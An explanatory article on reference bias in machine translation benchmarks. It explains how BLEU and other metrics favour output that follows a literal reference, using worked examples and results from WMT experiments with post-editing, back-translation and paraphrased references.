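# Reference bias in translation benchmarks: how literal reference translations penalise valid alternatives

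## How a reference translation becomes a score, and where literalness enters

Reference bias in machine translation evaluation is the tendency of automatic metrics to give higher scores to output that resembles one particular human translation than to output that expresses the same meaning in other words. Researchers usually measure progress by running a translation system on a fixed set of texts and scoring each output by how closely it resembles a professional's translation, called the reference. This method creates the bias because most sentences have many correct translations, and the reference is only one of them.

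People who translate for test sets often keep the word order and sentence structure of the original, so their references tend to be literal, meaning close to the source in order, structure and word choice. A natural, or paraphrased, translation can be just as accurate. But if the reference is literal, a system that copies English syntax into German may score above one that writes as a German author would. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) points out that developers choose architectures, settings and training data mostly by automatic scores, because human evaluation at that pace would be too expensive. A bias towards literal translation in the scores therefore leads to the same bias in the systems.

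### The parts of a benchmark

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) is the main supplier of test sets and runs yearly competitions, called shared tasks, on common data. Each record in the test file that WMT (2026) released for its evaluation task contains a source segment, a reference, and the output of every competing system, labelled by system. Another field records whether a person translated the reference from scratch, a person corrected machine output, or an automatic procedure produced it. Segments were single sentences up to 2024 and have been longer passages since. Many older test sets also mix texts first written in the source language with texts translated into it from the target language, which has its own effects.

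A benchmark combines this file with a metric, the rule that converts an output into a score, and a set of human ratings, which researchers use to check whether the metric can be trusted.

WMT has changed how it collects ratings several times. Before 2017, its raters compared competing outputs and recorded only which was better. Direct assessment followed, in which raters score a translation from 0 to 100 for how adequately it expresses the meaning. In the two methods now in use, annotators mark errors. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), they give each faulty stretch of text a category, such as fluency or punctuation, and a severity. A minor error generally takes one point off the score and a major one takes off five. Under ESA (Error Span Annotation), they mark spans and severities but not categories, then rate the translation on a slider from 0 to 100, where the guidelines describe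 33 as "flawed" and 66 as "good". *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used ESA ratings for fourteen language pairs and MQM ratings for two. For 2026 the organisers moved to a contrastive form of ESA that shows annotators three systems' outputs side by side.

Raters who work from the source text never look at the reference, so their ratings are an independent check on it. When human ratings and automatic scores conflict, WMT gives precedence to the human ratings. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published an automatic ranking of that year's entrants in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, but warned that human evaluation would supersede it, partly because automatic scores may be inflated for systems that use a metric to choose among their own candidate translations.

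### Types of metric

Overlap metrics count the pieces of text that the output and the reference share. BLEU, the most widely used, counts sequences of words. chrF counts sequences of characters, so *Harlem* and *Harlems* match in part, whereas BLEU counts them as a mismatch.

Embedding-based metrics such as BERTScore and YiSi-1 give partial credit for synonyms. A pretrained language model turns each word, in its context, into a vector. The metric then pairs words in the output with words in the reference that have similar vectors, and scores the output by how similar the paired vectors are.

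Learned metrics are neural models trained on human ratings. COMET-22 takes in the source, the output and the reference, and its developers trained it on direct assessments from WMT's 2017 to 2019 campaigns and another set of rated translations. MetricX-25 starts from Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, and is trained on ratings that WMT gathered between 2015 and 2023. Some learned metrics use only the source and the output, which is called quality estimation (QE). CometKiwi is the standard example. General-purpose language models can also do QE when prompted for a rating, and Lavie's team tried twelve of them that way.

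Overlap metrics depend on the exact wording of the reference, so its style affects them most. Metrics that use embeddings or are trained on ratings depend on that wording less. QE metrics don't use a reference, though a QE model may still have learned to favour literal output from its training data.

### How researchers test a metric

A metric is useful to the extent that it agrees with human raters, and researchers usually express the agreement as a correlation over a group of systems. Kendall's tau is the simplest measure to work by hand. Take every possible pair of systems, count the pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the number of pairs:

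τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Suppose three systems compete: one writes natural translations, one writes literal translations, and one is weak. The raters rank them natural, literal, weak, but a metric with a literal reference ranks them literal, natural, weak. The metric agrees with the raters on two of the three pairs and disagrees on natural against literal, so Kendall's τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Perfect agreement gives 1 and a fully reversed order gives −1.

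With ten systems and the same single swap at the top, 44 of the 45 pairs agree, and τ rises to 0.96 even though the metric still puts the wrong system first. Freitag and colleagues point out that τ is computed over all pairs, so any metric that can tell very good systems from very bad ones will correlate well when the systems vary widely in quality. A high τ can therefore hide misjudgements among strong systems, which are the errors that reference bias produces.

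Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric and the human raters rank in the same order, two thirds in the three-system case. Like other rank-based measures, it ignores how far apart two systems are. Pearson's correlation uses the distances, but a single outlier can distort it. Lavie and colleagues compared whole systems using soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for the statistical certainty of each difference in both the human and metric scores. A metric therefore loses little for reversing two systems that raters could hardly separate.

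### The BLEU formula

BLEU dates from IBM's research laboratory at the start of the 2000s. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, gave a short account of the reasoning. Human judges are slow and expensive, developers need feedback constantly, and a translation is probably good if it is close to what professionals write. To measure closeness, BLEU uses n-grams, that is, runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4:

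BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with each n-gram credited at most as often as the reference contains it. The fourth root makes the result a geometric average of the four shares. BP is the brevity penalty. Without it a system could output only the few words it was sure of and get near-perfect precision. If the output has c words and the reference r words, then

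BP = 1 when c ≥ r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) when c < r.

An output identical to the reference scores 1, which researchers usually write as 100. They normally add up the n-gram counts over the whole test set before dividing, because a sentence scored alone gets zero if it has no matching 4-gram. Programs that score single sentences often avoid the zero by smoothing, which replaces empty counts with small positive values.

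Papineni treated single-word matches as evidence of adequacy and longer matches as evidence of fluency, on the stated condition that the references are fluent and faithful. Papineni also acknowledged that a sentence sharing no words with the references scores zero, however fluent it is. The intended remedy was to use several references by different translators, so that more of the legitimate variation would count, but most scoring today uses only one. For example, the BLEU baseline in the 2025 evaluation task used a single reference per segment.

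### A headline worked by hand

The following English headline, with its German translation, comes from the paper by Freitag's team, who asked linguists to paraphrase existing references:

- Source: "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle."
- Literal reference: "Die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen, da Kirchen in Harlem Probleme haben."

This example compares two hypothetical systems, one with a literal output and one with a natural output. The literal output is invented, and the natural one is a linguist's paraphrase, treated here as machine output.

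- Literal output: "Die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen, während Kirchen in Harlem kämpfen."
- Natural output: "Die Probleme in Harlems Kirchen lassen die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen."

The natural sentence reads, word for word, "the problems in Harlem's churches make the bells of St. Martin fall silent". The scoring here treats "St." as one token and each comma and full stop as a token, distinguishes upper and lower case, and applies no smoothing. With this tokenisation, the reference has 14 tokens and each output has 13.

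Eleven of the literal output's 13 tokens occur in the reference, all but *während* and *kämpfen*. The first seven tokens, from *Die* to the comma, match the reference exactly, which gives six matching 2-grams, five 3-grams and four 4-grams. The phrase *Kirchen in Harlem* adds two 2-grams and one 3-gram. The shares of matching 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-grams are therefore 11/13, 8/12, 6/11 and 4/10. Their product is 0.1231, and its fourth root is 0.592. The output is one token shorter than the reference, so BP = e^(1 − 14/13) = 0.926, and the score is 0.548, or 54.8.

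The natural output matches on ten tokens but loses the matches on *Harlems*, *lassen* and the lower-case *die*. Its only long match is *Glocken von St. Martin verstummen*, which gives four 2-grams, three 3-grams and two 4-grams. The product of the shares is 0.0140, and its fourth root is 0.344. After the brevity penalty, the score is 31.8.

The table gives these counts and three other comparisons. The "second paraphrase" is another version by the paper's linguists. It opens "Die Kirchen in Harlem kämpfen mit Problemen" (the churches in Harlem are struggling with problems) and continues "und so läuten die Glocken von St. Martin nicht mehr" (and so the bells of St. Martin no longer ring).

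| Output | Reference | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 11/13 | 8/12 | 6/11 | 4/10 | 0.926 | 54.8 |
| Natural | Literal | 10/13 | 4/12 | 3/11 | 2/10 | 0.926 | 31.8 |
| Second paraphrase | Literal | 10/19 | 5/18 | 3/17 | 1/16 | 1 | 20.0 |
| Literal | Natural | 9/13 | 4/12 | 3/11 | 2/10 | 1 | 33.5 |
| Second paraphrase | Natural | 9/19 | 4/18 | 3/17 | 2/16 | 1 | 22.0 |

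The 23-point gap between the first two rows comes almost entirely from word order rather than word choice. The literal output matches on 11 single words and the natural one on 10. But the natural output has exactly half as many matches at each longer n-gram length, because it puts the churches before the bells. Longer matches are meant to measure fluency, but in this pair they reflect whether the output begins where the English headline begins.

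If the natural sentence becomes the reference, the literal output drops to 33.5, almost the score that the natural output had before. BLEU measures how closely an output matches the reference, without considering which sentence reads better. A natural reference does not necessarily raise the scores of other natural outputs. In the last row, the second paraphrase scores only 22.0, still below the literal output, because two free renderings can differ from each other as much as either differs from a literal one. However, the literal output's lead over that paraphrase shrinks from about 35 points to about 11.

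The literal output is arguably the worst German of the three. *Kämpfen* without a complement suggests fighting more than getting into difficulties, and a German editor would probably want something like *kämpfen ums Überleben*, "struggle for survival". Yet it scores far higher than the other two against the literal reference.

The exact scores depend on how the text is prepared. Ignoring capital letters raises the natural output's score to 40.0, because *die Glocken von* now matches, and leaves the literal output's at 54.8. Splitting "St." into two tokens, as some standard tokenisers do, gives 58.6 for the literal output and 37.9 for the natural one. The literal output scores higher in each case, but the scores can shift by several points, which is why *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) argues that BLEU scores are comparable only when researchers have processed the reference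 in the same way.

### Why references lean the same way

A single headline is little evidence of bias across a test set. WMT's 2019 English–German test set had 1,997 sentences. If its references had departed from English syntax as often as they kept it, a literal system would have gained on some sentences and lost on others, and much of the difference would have cancelled out. A lasting bias requires references that share a tendency. Translation scholars have described such a tendency for decades. They call it translationese, meaning the traces that the source language and the act of translating leave in a translated text. The linguist Martin Gellerstam used the word in 1986 about Swedish novels translated from English.

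Scholars have traced the distinctive features of translated text to different causes. Gideon Toury emphasised interference, where features of the source language, such as its word order, sentence structure or preferred vocabulary, carry over into the translation. Mona Baker emphasised effects that appear whatever the source language. These include simplification, where the translator makes the message or the language plainer than the original, and explicitation, where the translator spells out what the original leaves implicit, for instance by adding a "therefore".

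Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, tested both ideas on speeches from the European Parliament. They took English translations from Finnish, French, German, Italian and Spanish, along with speeches originally in English, and split them into chunks of about 2,000 words. They described each chunk only by how often it used 300 function words, such as *of* and *also*, so that subject matter could not reveal the source language. A statistical classifier then picked the correct source language out of five for 92.7% of the translated chunks, compared with 20% by chance, which shows that interference affects even function words. Most errors were among French, Italian and Spanish, which resemble one another.

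A second classifier, trained on translations from all five languages together, distinguished translated from original English with 96.7% accuracy, so translations from different languages also share features. Translated speeches used *the* more often (15.3% of words against 13.7%), *furthermore* four times as often, and pronouns such as *he* less often. Koppel and Ordan suggest explicitation or simplification as explanations but leave the question open. The shared features are weaker than the language-specific ones. A classifier trained to spot translations from one Romance language was 84.5% to 91.5% accurate on another, but accuracy for pairings of Finnish with the other languages was mostly near 60%, not far above chance.

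These results concern long chunks of English text. The signal is weaker in shorter passages, as Griebel and Underwood (2026) found in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, which tested single paragraphs of novels. When they replaced every word with its part of speech, their classifier still separated translated from original English 76% of the time. Translationese is a difference in how often certain patterns occur, so nobody can reliably identify it from one sentence. Twitto, Ordan and Wintner (2015), in *SMT with Prediction of Translationese*, stress that it does not indicate poor translation.

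Translationese and literalness overlap but are not the same. Interference makes a reference literal, but some other components of translationese do not. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) summarises Baker's list of typical features, which includes a preference for conventional grammar and even an exaggeration of features typical of the target language. A reference can therefore be translationese because it is plain or uses stock phrases, while departing freely from the source's word order. Interference matters most for an overlap metric because copied word order affects every n-gram longer than one word.

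The working conditions behind test sets probably strengthen interference. A metric compares segment with segment, so each source segment needs its own counterpart in the reference. For the 2019 English–German set, the translators worked through the texts in sequence and kept a one-to-one alignment between sentences. Under that rule a translator cannot merge two short sentences, split a long one, or move a cause into the sentence before. Each translation starts from a single English sentence, and a similar subject and word order are usually acceptable in German. Keeping them takes less effort than rebuilding the sentence, and a reviewer can check the result more quickly. This is an inference from the procedure, and the rule can only be part of the cause, since the parliamentary speeches show heavy interference even though they were not translated to meet a benchmark's requirements.

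### A literal reference and a wrong one

References also contain mistakes, and the distorted scores that result are easily blamed on literalness. Graham and colleagues reanalysed ratings of human and machine translations from a 2018 Chinese–English evaluation. On sentences originally written in Chinese, WMT's official reference averaged 61.1 out of 100, below both a newly commissioned human translation (67.1) and the best machine output (64.8). These averages cover only 92 different sentences, so the exact ordering may not hold, but a reference that raters score below the systems it is supposed to measure is a poor standard whatever its style.

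The bias discussed here remains even when the reference is correct. If the Harlem reference had named the wrong saint, every correct output would lose points, whether literal or natural, and a proofreader could fix the reference by changing a word. The actual reference names the right saint and reports the right event, so a proofreader would find nothing to correct, and the loss falls almost entirely on the output with a different sentence structure. Raters asked how well a reference conveys its source will therefore notice a mistranslation but miss this bias. When Freitag and colleagues asked raters this about the official English–German references of 2019, the average rating was 85.3 out of 100, which the references could have received even if every sentence followed English word order.

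A natural rendering can also change the meaning. The English headline joins its two halves with "as", which can mean "while" or "because". The literal output uses *während* ("while"), and the literal reference uses *da*, which leans towards "because". The paraphrase goes further by making the problems the subject of a causal verb, so that they silence the bells. That is a likely reading of the headline, but not the only one. A rater could reasonably mark the paraphrase down for adding a cause, so some of what looks like bias against natural output may be a fair penalty for a shift in meaning.

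The frequency of such shifts is harder to establish. Griebel and Underwood looked for a trade-off between fluency and faithfulness in 130,486 paragraphs of translated fiction. They measured fluency by likeness to text originally written in English, and faithfulness with CometKiwi. More fluent paragraphs scored as slightly less faithful, but the correlation was only −0.04 overall, −0.09 for paragraphs under 100 words, and close to zero for longer ones. CometKiwi was trained on human ratings of translations, and if it gives higher scores to sentences that mirror their source, part of even that small correlation comes from its bias toward literal text.

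## More natural output that lost BLEU: post-editing and back-translation, 2019

Two experiments from 2019 looked for reference bias in whole systems rather than single sentences. Teams at Google and Facebook each studied a method that makes machine translation read more like original writing. Human raters judged the new output better than the old, or about as good. BLEU rose on the half of each test set where the references were sentences that journalists had written in the target language, but it fell or barely moved on the half where the references were translations.

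### Two kinds of test item

*Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)* (Barrault, Bojar and colleagues, 2019) describes how WMT built its test sets until 2018. For a language pair such as English–German, the organisers took 1,500 sentences of English news and commissioned German translations, then took 1,500 sentences of German news and commissioned English translations. They used all 3,000 pairs to test systems in both directions, which halved the cost.

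An English-to-German test on such a pool contains source-original and target-original items. In a source-original item, a journalist wrote the English and a translator produced the German reference. In a target-original item, a journalist wrote the German and a translator produced the English, so the system's input is translationese and the reference is original German. The test files record the original language of every document, so anyone can score the two halves separately, but the usual BLEU score pooled them.

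### Rewriting German as German

Automatic post-editing means running a second model over a translation to correct it. Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, built a post-editor that needs no examples of corrected translations, only ordinary German text. They trained it in three steps:

1. They trained two translation systems on existing sentence pairs, one from English to German and one from German to English.
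2. They took 216.5 million sentences of German news and translated each one into English and back into German. The round trip keeps most of the content but leaves German that reads like machine translation.
3. They trained a third model to turn each round-trip sentence back into the sentence the journalist had written.

When the team put the German side of their test sets through the round trip, the output scored only 40.9 BLEU against the originals and used 29,635 distinct words, compared with 33,814 in the originals. The third model therefore learns to restore varied vocabulary as well as word order. In use, a translation system turns English into German, and the post-editor rewrites the German without access to the English.

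The post-editor corrects mistakes as well as style. The translation system rendered "Obama receives Netanyahu" as *Obama erhält Netanjahu*, using the verb for receiving a parcel. The post-editor replaced *erhält* with *empfängt*, the verb for receiving a guest.

Freitag and his co-authors applied the post-editor to two English–German systems. The basic one was trained on about five million human-translated sentence pairs, and the stronger one was also trained on back-translated text (explained below). Three crowd workers rated each output sentence for fluency on a five-point scale. They were also shown the source and judged whether the translation contradicted it. Accuracy is the share of sentences that did not contradict the source. The table gives the results on WMT's 2016 test set, before and after post-editing.

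| System | Half of the test set | BLEU | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | English-original | 38.2 → 32.2 | 4.49 → 4.59 | 94.4% → 95.0% |
| Basic | German-original | 29.9 → 35.7 | 4.65 → 4.77 | 95.6% → 98.4% |
| Stronger | English-original | 38.7 → 32.9 | 4.64 → 4.63 | 95.8% → 96.2% |
| Stronger | German-original | 37.6 → 38.5 | 4.79 → 4.82 | 98.2% → 98.0% |

For the basic system, BLEU and the raters agree on the German-original half but disagree on the English-original half, where post-editing lowered BLEU by six points and raised both ratings. Fluency in that half rose by 0.10, which closed more than half of the gap between the system and the human references, which the raters scored at only 4.67.

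The evidence that post-editing improved the output is less convincing for the stronger system. On English-original sentences, its fluency fell by 0.01 and its accuracy rose by 0.4 points. On the 2017 test set, fluency rose by 0.03 and accuracy by one point. Freitag and colleagues call the post-edited output consistently more fluent and more accurate, but for this system their ratings support only "about as good". They report neither how many sentences the crowd workers rated nor a significance test, so differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence. The ratings still count against BLEU, because a developer who saw a drop of nearly six points would normally discard the change, and the raters found no matching loss of quality.

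Over the test sets of 2014 to 2017, post-editing lowered the basic system's average BLEU from 33.1 to 29.8 on English-original text and raised it from 27.7 to 33.3 on German-original text. The pooled score rose only from 31.2 to 31.4, which made post-editing appear to have almost no effect.

The team then post-edited only the German-original sentences, and the pooled average rose to 33.4. The same method added 0.8 and 0.5 points to the two best entries of WMT 2018, from Microsoft and Cambridge. It raises the benchmark score but does little for users, because people translating into German usually start from text originally written in English, which the method leaves unchanged.

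The paper's tables are more reliable than its discussion section. The discussion calls the English-original half of the 2016 set "target-language-original", although English is the source language, so its conclusion rests on swapped labels. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020) make the same swap in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, where they summarise the experiment as evidence that BLEU misleads on target-original data.

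As a control, Freitag's team trained the post-editor in reverse, to turn natural German into round-trip German, and applied it to the basic system's output. On the English-original half it averaged 30.6 BLEU, above the normal post-editor's 29.8, and they conclude that this half favours text marked by translation. The evidence is weak, because the two scores differ by only 0.8 points and the reversed model also scored 2.5 points below the unedited output, so rewriting lowered BLEU in either direction. The reversed model may also have added errors, and the paper gives no human ratings of its output.

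The normal post-editor beat the reversed one by 8.2 BLEU points (33.3 against 25.1) on the half of the test set where the reference was written in German by a journalist, but it had no lead on the half where the reference was a translation.

### Back-translation: a gain that BLEU recorded on only half the text

Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences, but good pairs are scarce. Back-translation creates more of them from text in a single language, which is plentiful. To improve an English-to-German system, developers first train a German-to-English system and use it to translate a large store of German text. They pair each machine-made English sentence with its German original, then train the English-to-German system on these pairs and the human-translated ones. The English side of the machine-made pairs is clumsy, but the German side, which the system learns to produce, is original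 writing.

By 2018 back-translation was standard among leading entrants, but its BLEU gains came mostly from target-original text. Facebook's English–German entry that year scored 45.8 on source-original text and 46.1 on target-original text, while Microsoft's scored 52.5 and 41.6. The gains may have come simply because systems trained on machine-translated English are good at handling translated English, which people rarely need translated. But human raters ranked Facebook's entry first, even though it was sixth by BLEU.

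In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) compared two systems in each of four directions, between English and German and between English and Russian. The baseline was trained only on human-translated pairs, while the other system was also trained on back-translated text (226 million sentences for English–German). The researchers worked at Facebook and had used back-translation in their own winning entry, but the raters did not know which system had produced which output.

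For the test, the team took 500 sentences originally written in each language of a pair, had professionals translate them, and then had the translations translated back. With these double translations, they could change only the source or only the reference while keeping the content fixed. Certified translators scored the outputs from 1 to 100 against the source text. The team standardised each rater's scores, so zero is that rater's average.

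Each cell of the table gives the baseline first and the system with back-translation second.

| Source | Reference | Measure | English–German | German–English | English–Russian | Russian–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Translation | BLEU | 33.7 → 32.3 | 40.3 → 38.6 | 31.3 → 31.9 | 43.8 → 41.2 |
| Original | Translation | Raters | −0.18 → −0.05 | −0.07 → 0.03 | −0.66 → −0.35 | −0.37 → −0.12 |
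| Translation | Original | BLEU | 31.3 → 38.9 | 43.0 → 48.7 | 40.5 → 50.6 | 31.8 → 40.3 |
| Translation | Original | Raters | −0.01 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.13 | 0.06 → 0.16 | −0.02 → 0.07 |
| Translation | Double translation | BLEU | 39.5 → 41.8 | 63.6 → 61.2 | 49.5 → 50.4 | 44.4 → 38.7 |

When the source text was itself a translation, back-translation raised BLEU by 5.7 to 10.1 points, and raters also preferred its output. When the source was original writing, BLEU fell in three of the four translation directions and rose by 0.6 points in the other, but raters preferred the back-translation system in all four, by statistically significant margins. Their preference was stronger on original text than on translated text in every direction. For Russian–English, it was 0.25 on original text and 0.09 on translated text, even though BLEU fell by 2.6 points on the original text.

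Edunov and colleagues tested the explanation that back-translation mainly helps with translated input. They replaced the original English sentences with their double translations, so that both systems received translated English with the same content, and scored the output against the same German references. The baseline's BLEU score rose from 33.7 to 39.7 and the back-translation system's from 32.3 to 39.2. Translated English is easier to translate, but it helped both systems about equally, which counts against that explanation.

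The last row of the table bears most directly on reference bias. It uses the same sources and outputs as the two rows above it, so the raters' verdict is the same. Only the reference changes, from a journalist's original sentence to a version that was translated and then translated back by a professional. Back-translation's gain shrank from 7.6 points to 2.3 for English–German and from 10.1 to 0.9 for English–Russian. For German–English, a gain of 5.7 became a loss of 2.4, and for Russian–English, a gain of 8.5 became a loss of 5.7.

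Edunov's team then asked why a translated reference fails to separate the systems. They had both English–German systems translate 76 million sentences of English news and trained one language model on each system's output. They then measured each model's perplexity on other German text. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the text a higher probability. On translated German, the two models had almost the same perplexity, 37.2 for the baseline and 36.8 for the back-translation system. On original German, the figures were 82.2 and 57.4. Back-translation had made the output more like original German without making it less like translated German, so a translated reference showed little difference between the systems.

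Native speakers compared 100 pairs of outputs without seeing the source. For German, they judged the back-translation system's output more fluent 50 times and the baseline's 33 times.

The team also tried four other metrics for English–German, including the embedding-based BERTScore, which showed the same problem as BLEU. The back-translation system had a slightly lower BERTScore when the source was original English (0.843 against 0.849) and a clearly higher one when the source was translated English (0.866 against 0.841). Soft matching of words evidently does not remove the bias.

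The experiment also hints at how references become literal. The new references came from professionals who translated one sentence at a time, whereas WMT's translators worked on whole documents. For English–German, the baseline scored 33.7 against the sentence-by-sentence references and 28.7 against WMT's. Two of the other directions showed a similar gap, and English–Russian showed almost none. A translator who sees only one sentence has little reason to depart from its structure, but the gap may also reflect different habits at different agencies.

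As a remedy, Edunov's team proposed reporting a language-model score alongside BLEU. A single model, trained on web text in the target language, scores every system's output, and lower perplexity counts as greater fluency. The model's training text must not overlap with the text used for back-translation, or the score will favour systems trained on the same sentences. On original source text, the back-translation system had lower perplexity in all four directions, for example 48.6 against 52.6 for English–German.

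A language model that evaluates only the output will give a good score to a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. The team therefore suggest using it to break ties when BLEU scores are close. But the better Russian–English system scored 2.6 BLEU points lower, which is too large a difference to count as a tie, and they leave how to weigh the two scores to later work.

A separate group, Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), found the same pattern for French–English in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*. They compared back-translation with forward translation, which trains a system on machine-translated target sentences. On the French-original part of the 2012 test set, BLEU was highest for forward translation (38.3), followed by the baseline (37.3) and back-translation (34.6). Four native English speakers rated fluency in the opposite order on a sample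 of French-original sentences from several years, giving back-translation 4.05 out of 5, the baseline 3.87 and forward translation 3.60, though they agreed with one another only weakly. Their adequacy ratings hardly differed between systems.

### Topic, errors and the limits of the evidence

The two halves of a test set differ in subject as well as in reference style. Bogoychev and Sennrich point out that French newspapers cover matters such as local elections in Quebec, while the English news in WMT's sets is mostly American or international. In *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2019) find that these differences are greatest between distant languages and severely affect back-translation when training data are scarce.

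A system trained on back-translated German news learns the names and stock phrases of the German press, and so does a post-editor trained on 216.5 million German news sentences. Some of the BLEU they gained on German-original text probably came from having trained on similar subject matter. Topic does not explain the shrinking gains in the last row of the table, because the news stories there stayed the same. But translating a journalist's German into English and back may remove a few local expressions, and a system that had learned those expressions would lose credit for them when the reference changes.

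Another way to make the test stricter is to keep one system and vary only the style of its output. Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019) did this for English–French in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*. They trained a classifier to tell original French from machine-translated French and used it to tag the pairs, out of 41 million in the training data, whose French side looked original. The translation model trained on this data could then produce either style depending on the tag, as a multilingual model produces French or German.

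On the source-original half of the 2014 test set, output in the translated style scored 44.6 BLEU and output in the natural style 41.5. Raters who saw the two side by side found the natural version more fluent in 30.7% of comparisons and the translated version more fluent in 24.2%. Adequacy ratings, at 4.72 and 4.67 on a six-point scale, were too close to separate.

This is the closest the 2019 work comes to a controlled comparison, but it covers one language pair, and the raters often disagreed. For English–German, the natural style lost far more BLEU, scoring 28.3 against 36.0, but nobody rated the output, so some of that loss may reflect worse translations. Riley and colleagues also state that a model can raise its BLEU score by producing translationese while its quality falls. Their ratings support this only when the translated style is compared with the natural style. Compared with an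 ordinary model without tags, the translated style raised both BLEU (from 43.9 to 44.6) and adequacy (from 4.51 to 4.67).

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that translated references give too little credit to natural output. They do not establish that literalness is the cause, because translationese has features other than copied structure, and every comparison above changed all of them at once. To isolate literalness, researchers would have to keep the source and outputs the same and rewrite the references to be less literal, as Freitag's group later did with WMT's 2019 set.

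### WMT drops the translated sources

Other researchers had been studying source texts rather than references. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable*, re-examined a Chinese–English system whose makers had claimed parity with human translators. The human translation was significantly better than the system's on text originally written in Chinese, but not on text that had been translated into Chinese from English. Translators tend to simplify, which makes translated text easier for a machine to translate, so the half of the test that used it inflated the system's results.

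Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, checked 17 translation directions from WMT 2016 to 2018. In every one, raters scored the best system lower on text originally written in the source language than on the whole test set. The gap ranged from 0.1 points out of 100 for Russian–English in 2018 to 13.4 for English–Turkish in 2017, and it was larger where systems were weaker. Some rankings also changed. In the 2016 Russian–English contest, a rule-based system rose from fifth to joint first when only text originally written in Russian counted. Most changes were among systems that the ratings could not reliably separate.

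Graham and colleagues reached the same view of human scores and also compared BLEU. For English–German, raters scored systems 6.5 points higher on average on target-original text, while BLEU was 6.3 points lower, with a drop for all but one of 63 systems. This pattern would fit if translated references resemble machine output more than original German does. But for German–English, every system's BLEU was higher on target-original text, by ten points on average. Because the source-original and target-original halves contain different sentences, neither BLEU difference alone is strong evidence about references.

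They recommended dropping target-original items altogether, because such items make systems look better than they are and nobody normally needs a machine to translate a text back into its original language.

WMT acted on the concern that year. In the call for entries, *translation task* (2019), the organisers announced that the test sets for established languages would contain only documents originally written in the source language. The final sets followed this rule for nearly every pair. The English–German set consisted entirely of news written in English and translated into German for the test.

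This removed one distortion but introduced another. In the old pool, half of the references were sentences written by German journalists, and that was the half on which BLEU had registered the gains from post-editing and back-translation. In the 2019 set, every reference was a translation. The organisers made matters worse by asking every agency to "translate as literally as possible" while keeping each sentence fluent. Sentence-by-sentence alignment already discouraged restructuring, and these instructions did so explicitly.

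Freitag and colleagues had instead recommended keeping both halves and reporting them separately. That would have preserved a natural reference as a check, though the source would have been unnatural. The ideal test item would have original writing on both sides, but Riley and colleagues could see no clear way to produce one, since one side of a translated pair is always a translation. Freitag's team suggested searching news in both languages for sentences that happen to match and having people remove the bad pairs, or using several references.

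The choice of test set design affected the scores developers saw. Averaged over the older test sets, the German post-editor raised the basic system's pooled BLEU by 0.2 points but lowered its source-original BLEU by 3.3. Under the new design, developers saw only the source-original score. According to Edunov's team, a system that relied on large-scale back-translation ranked first in human evaluation at WMT 2019 but eighth by BLEU.

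## Paraphrased references for the WMT 2019 English–German test

In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that the 2019 work lacked, changing only the references of WMT's 2019 English–German test. That test had 22 entrants, the most of any language pair that year, and their outputs had the highest adequacy ratings. Strong systems were the most important to compare because raters and automatic scores had disagreed about the best English–German system in both 2018 and 2019.

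### Four references for the same sentences

The test came with one reference per sentence. The team bought a second translation from a professional service, partly to see how much the scores would change with a different translator using the same method. Ten native German-speaking linguists shared the work equally. They could not use dictionaries, translation memories or machine translation, and the service installed a tool that stopped them from copying the English or pasting into the German. The team also shuffled the sentences so that several linguists worked on each document and no one person's habits shaped a whole text.

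Other linguists at the same service then paraphrased the existing translations. In a trial on 100 sentences, the team simply asked for a paraphrase. The linguists made only minor changes, and the automatic scores hardly moved. Someone who receives a correct sentence has little reason to rebuild it. The team therefore rewrote the task and asked linguists to paraphrase each sentence "as much as possible" in four steps:

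1. Read the sentence several times until its meaning is clear.
2. Write down the key concepts.
3. Compose a new version without looking at the sentence.
4. Compare the two, and change any phrases that are still too similar.

The instructions also suggested starting at a different point, using as many synonyms as possible and changing the sentence structure. The third step, working from notes, probably matters most because the linguist can no longer see the original word order. The two German paraphrases of the Harlem headline came from this task.

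The linguists paraphrased both translations, which gave four references. Raters then scored each version of each sentence from 0 to 100 for how adequately it expressed the English, with three ratings per sentence. The team also built three composite references by choosing the highest-rated version of each sentence from the two translations, the two paraphrases, or all four.

The table gives the average adequacy of each reference and Kendall's τ between BLEU and WMT's human ranking of the 22 systems. The last three rows are for BLEU with several references, which counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of them.

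| Reference | Adequacy | τ for BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| New translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of WMT's translation | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the new translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Best-rated translation | 92.8 | 0.78 |
| Best-rated paraphrase | 89.1 | 0.78 |
| Best-rated of all four | 95.3 | 0.79 |
| Both translations at once | – | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases at once | – | 0.79 |
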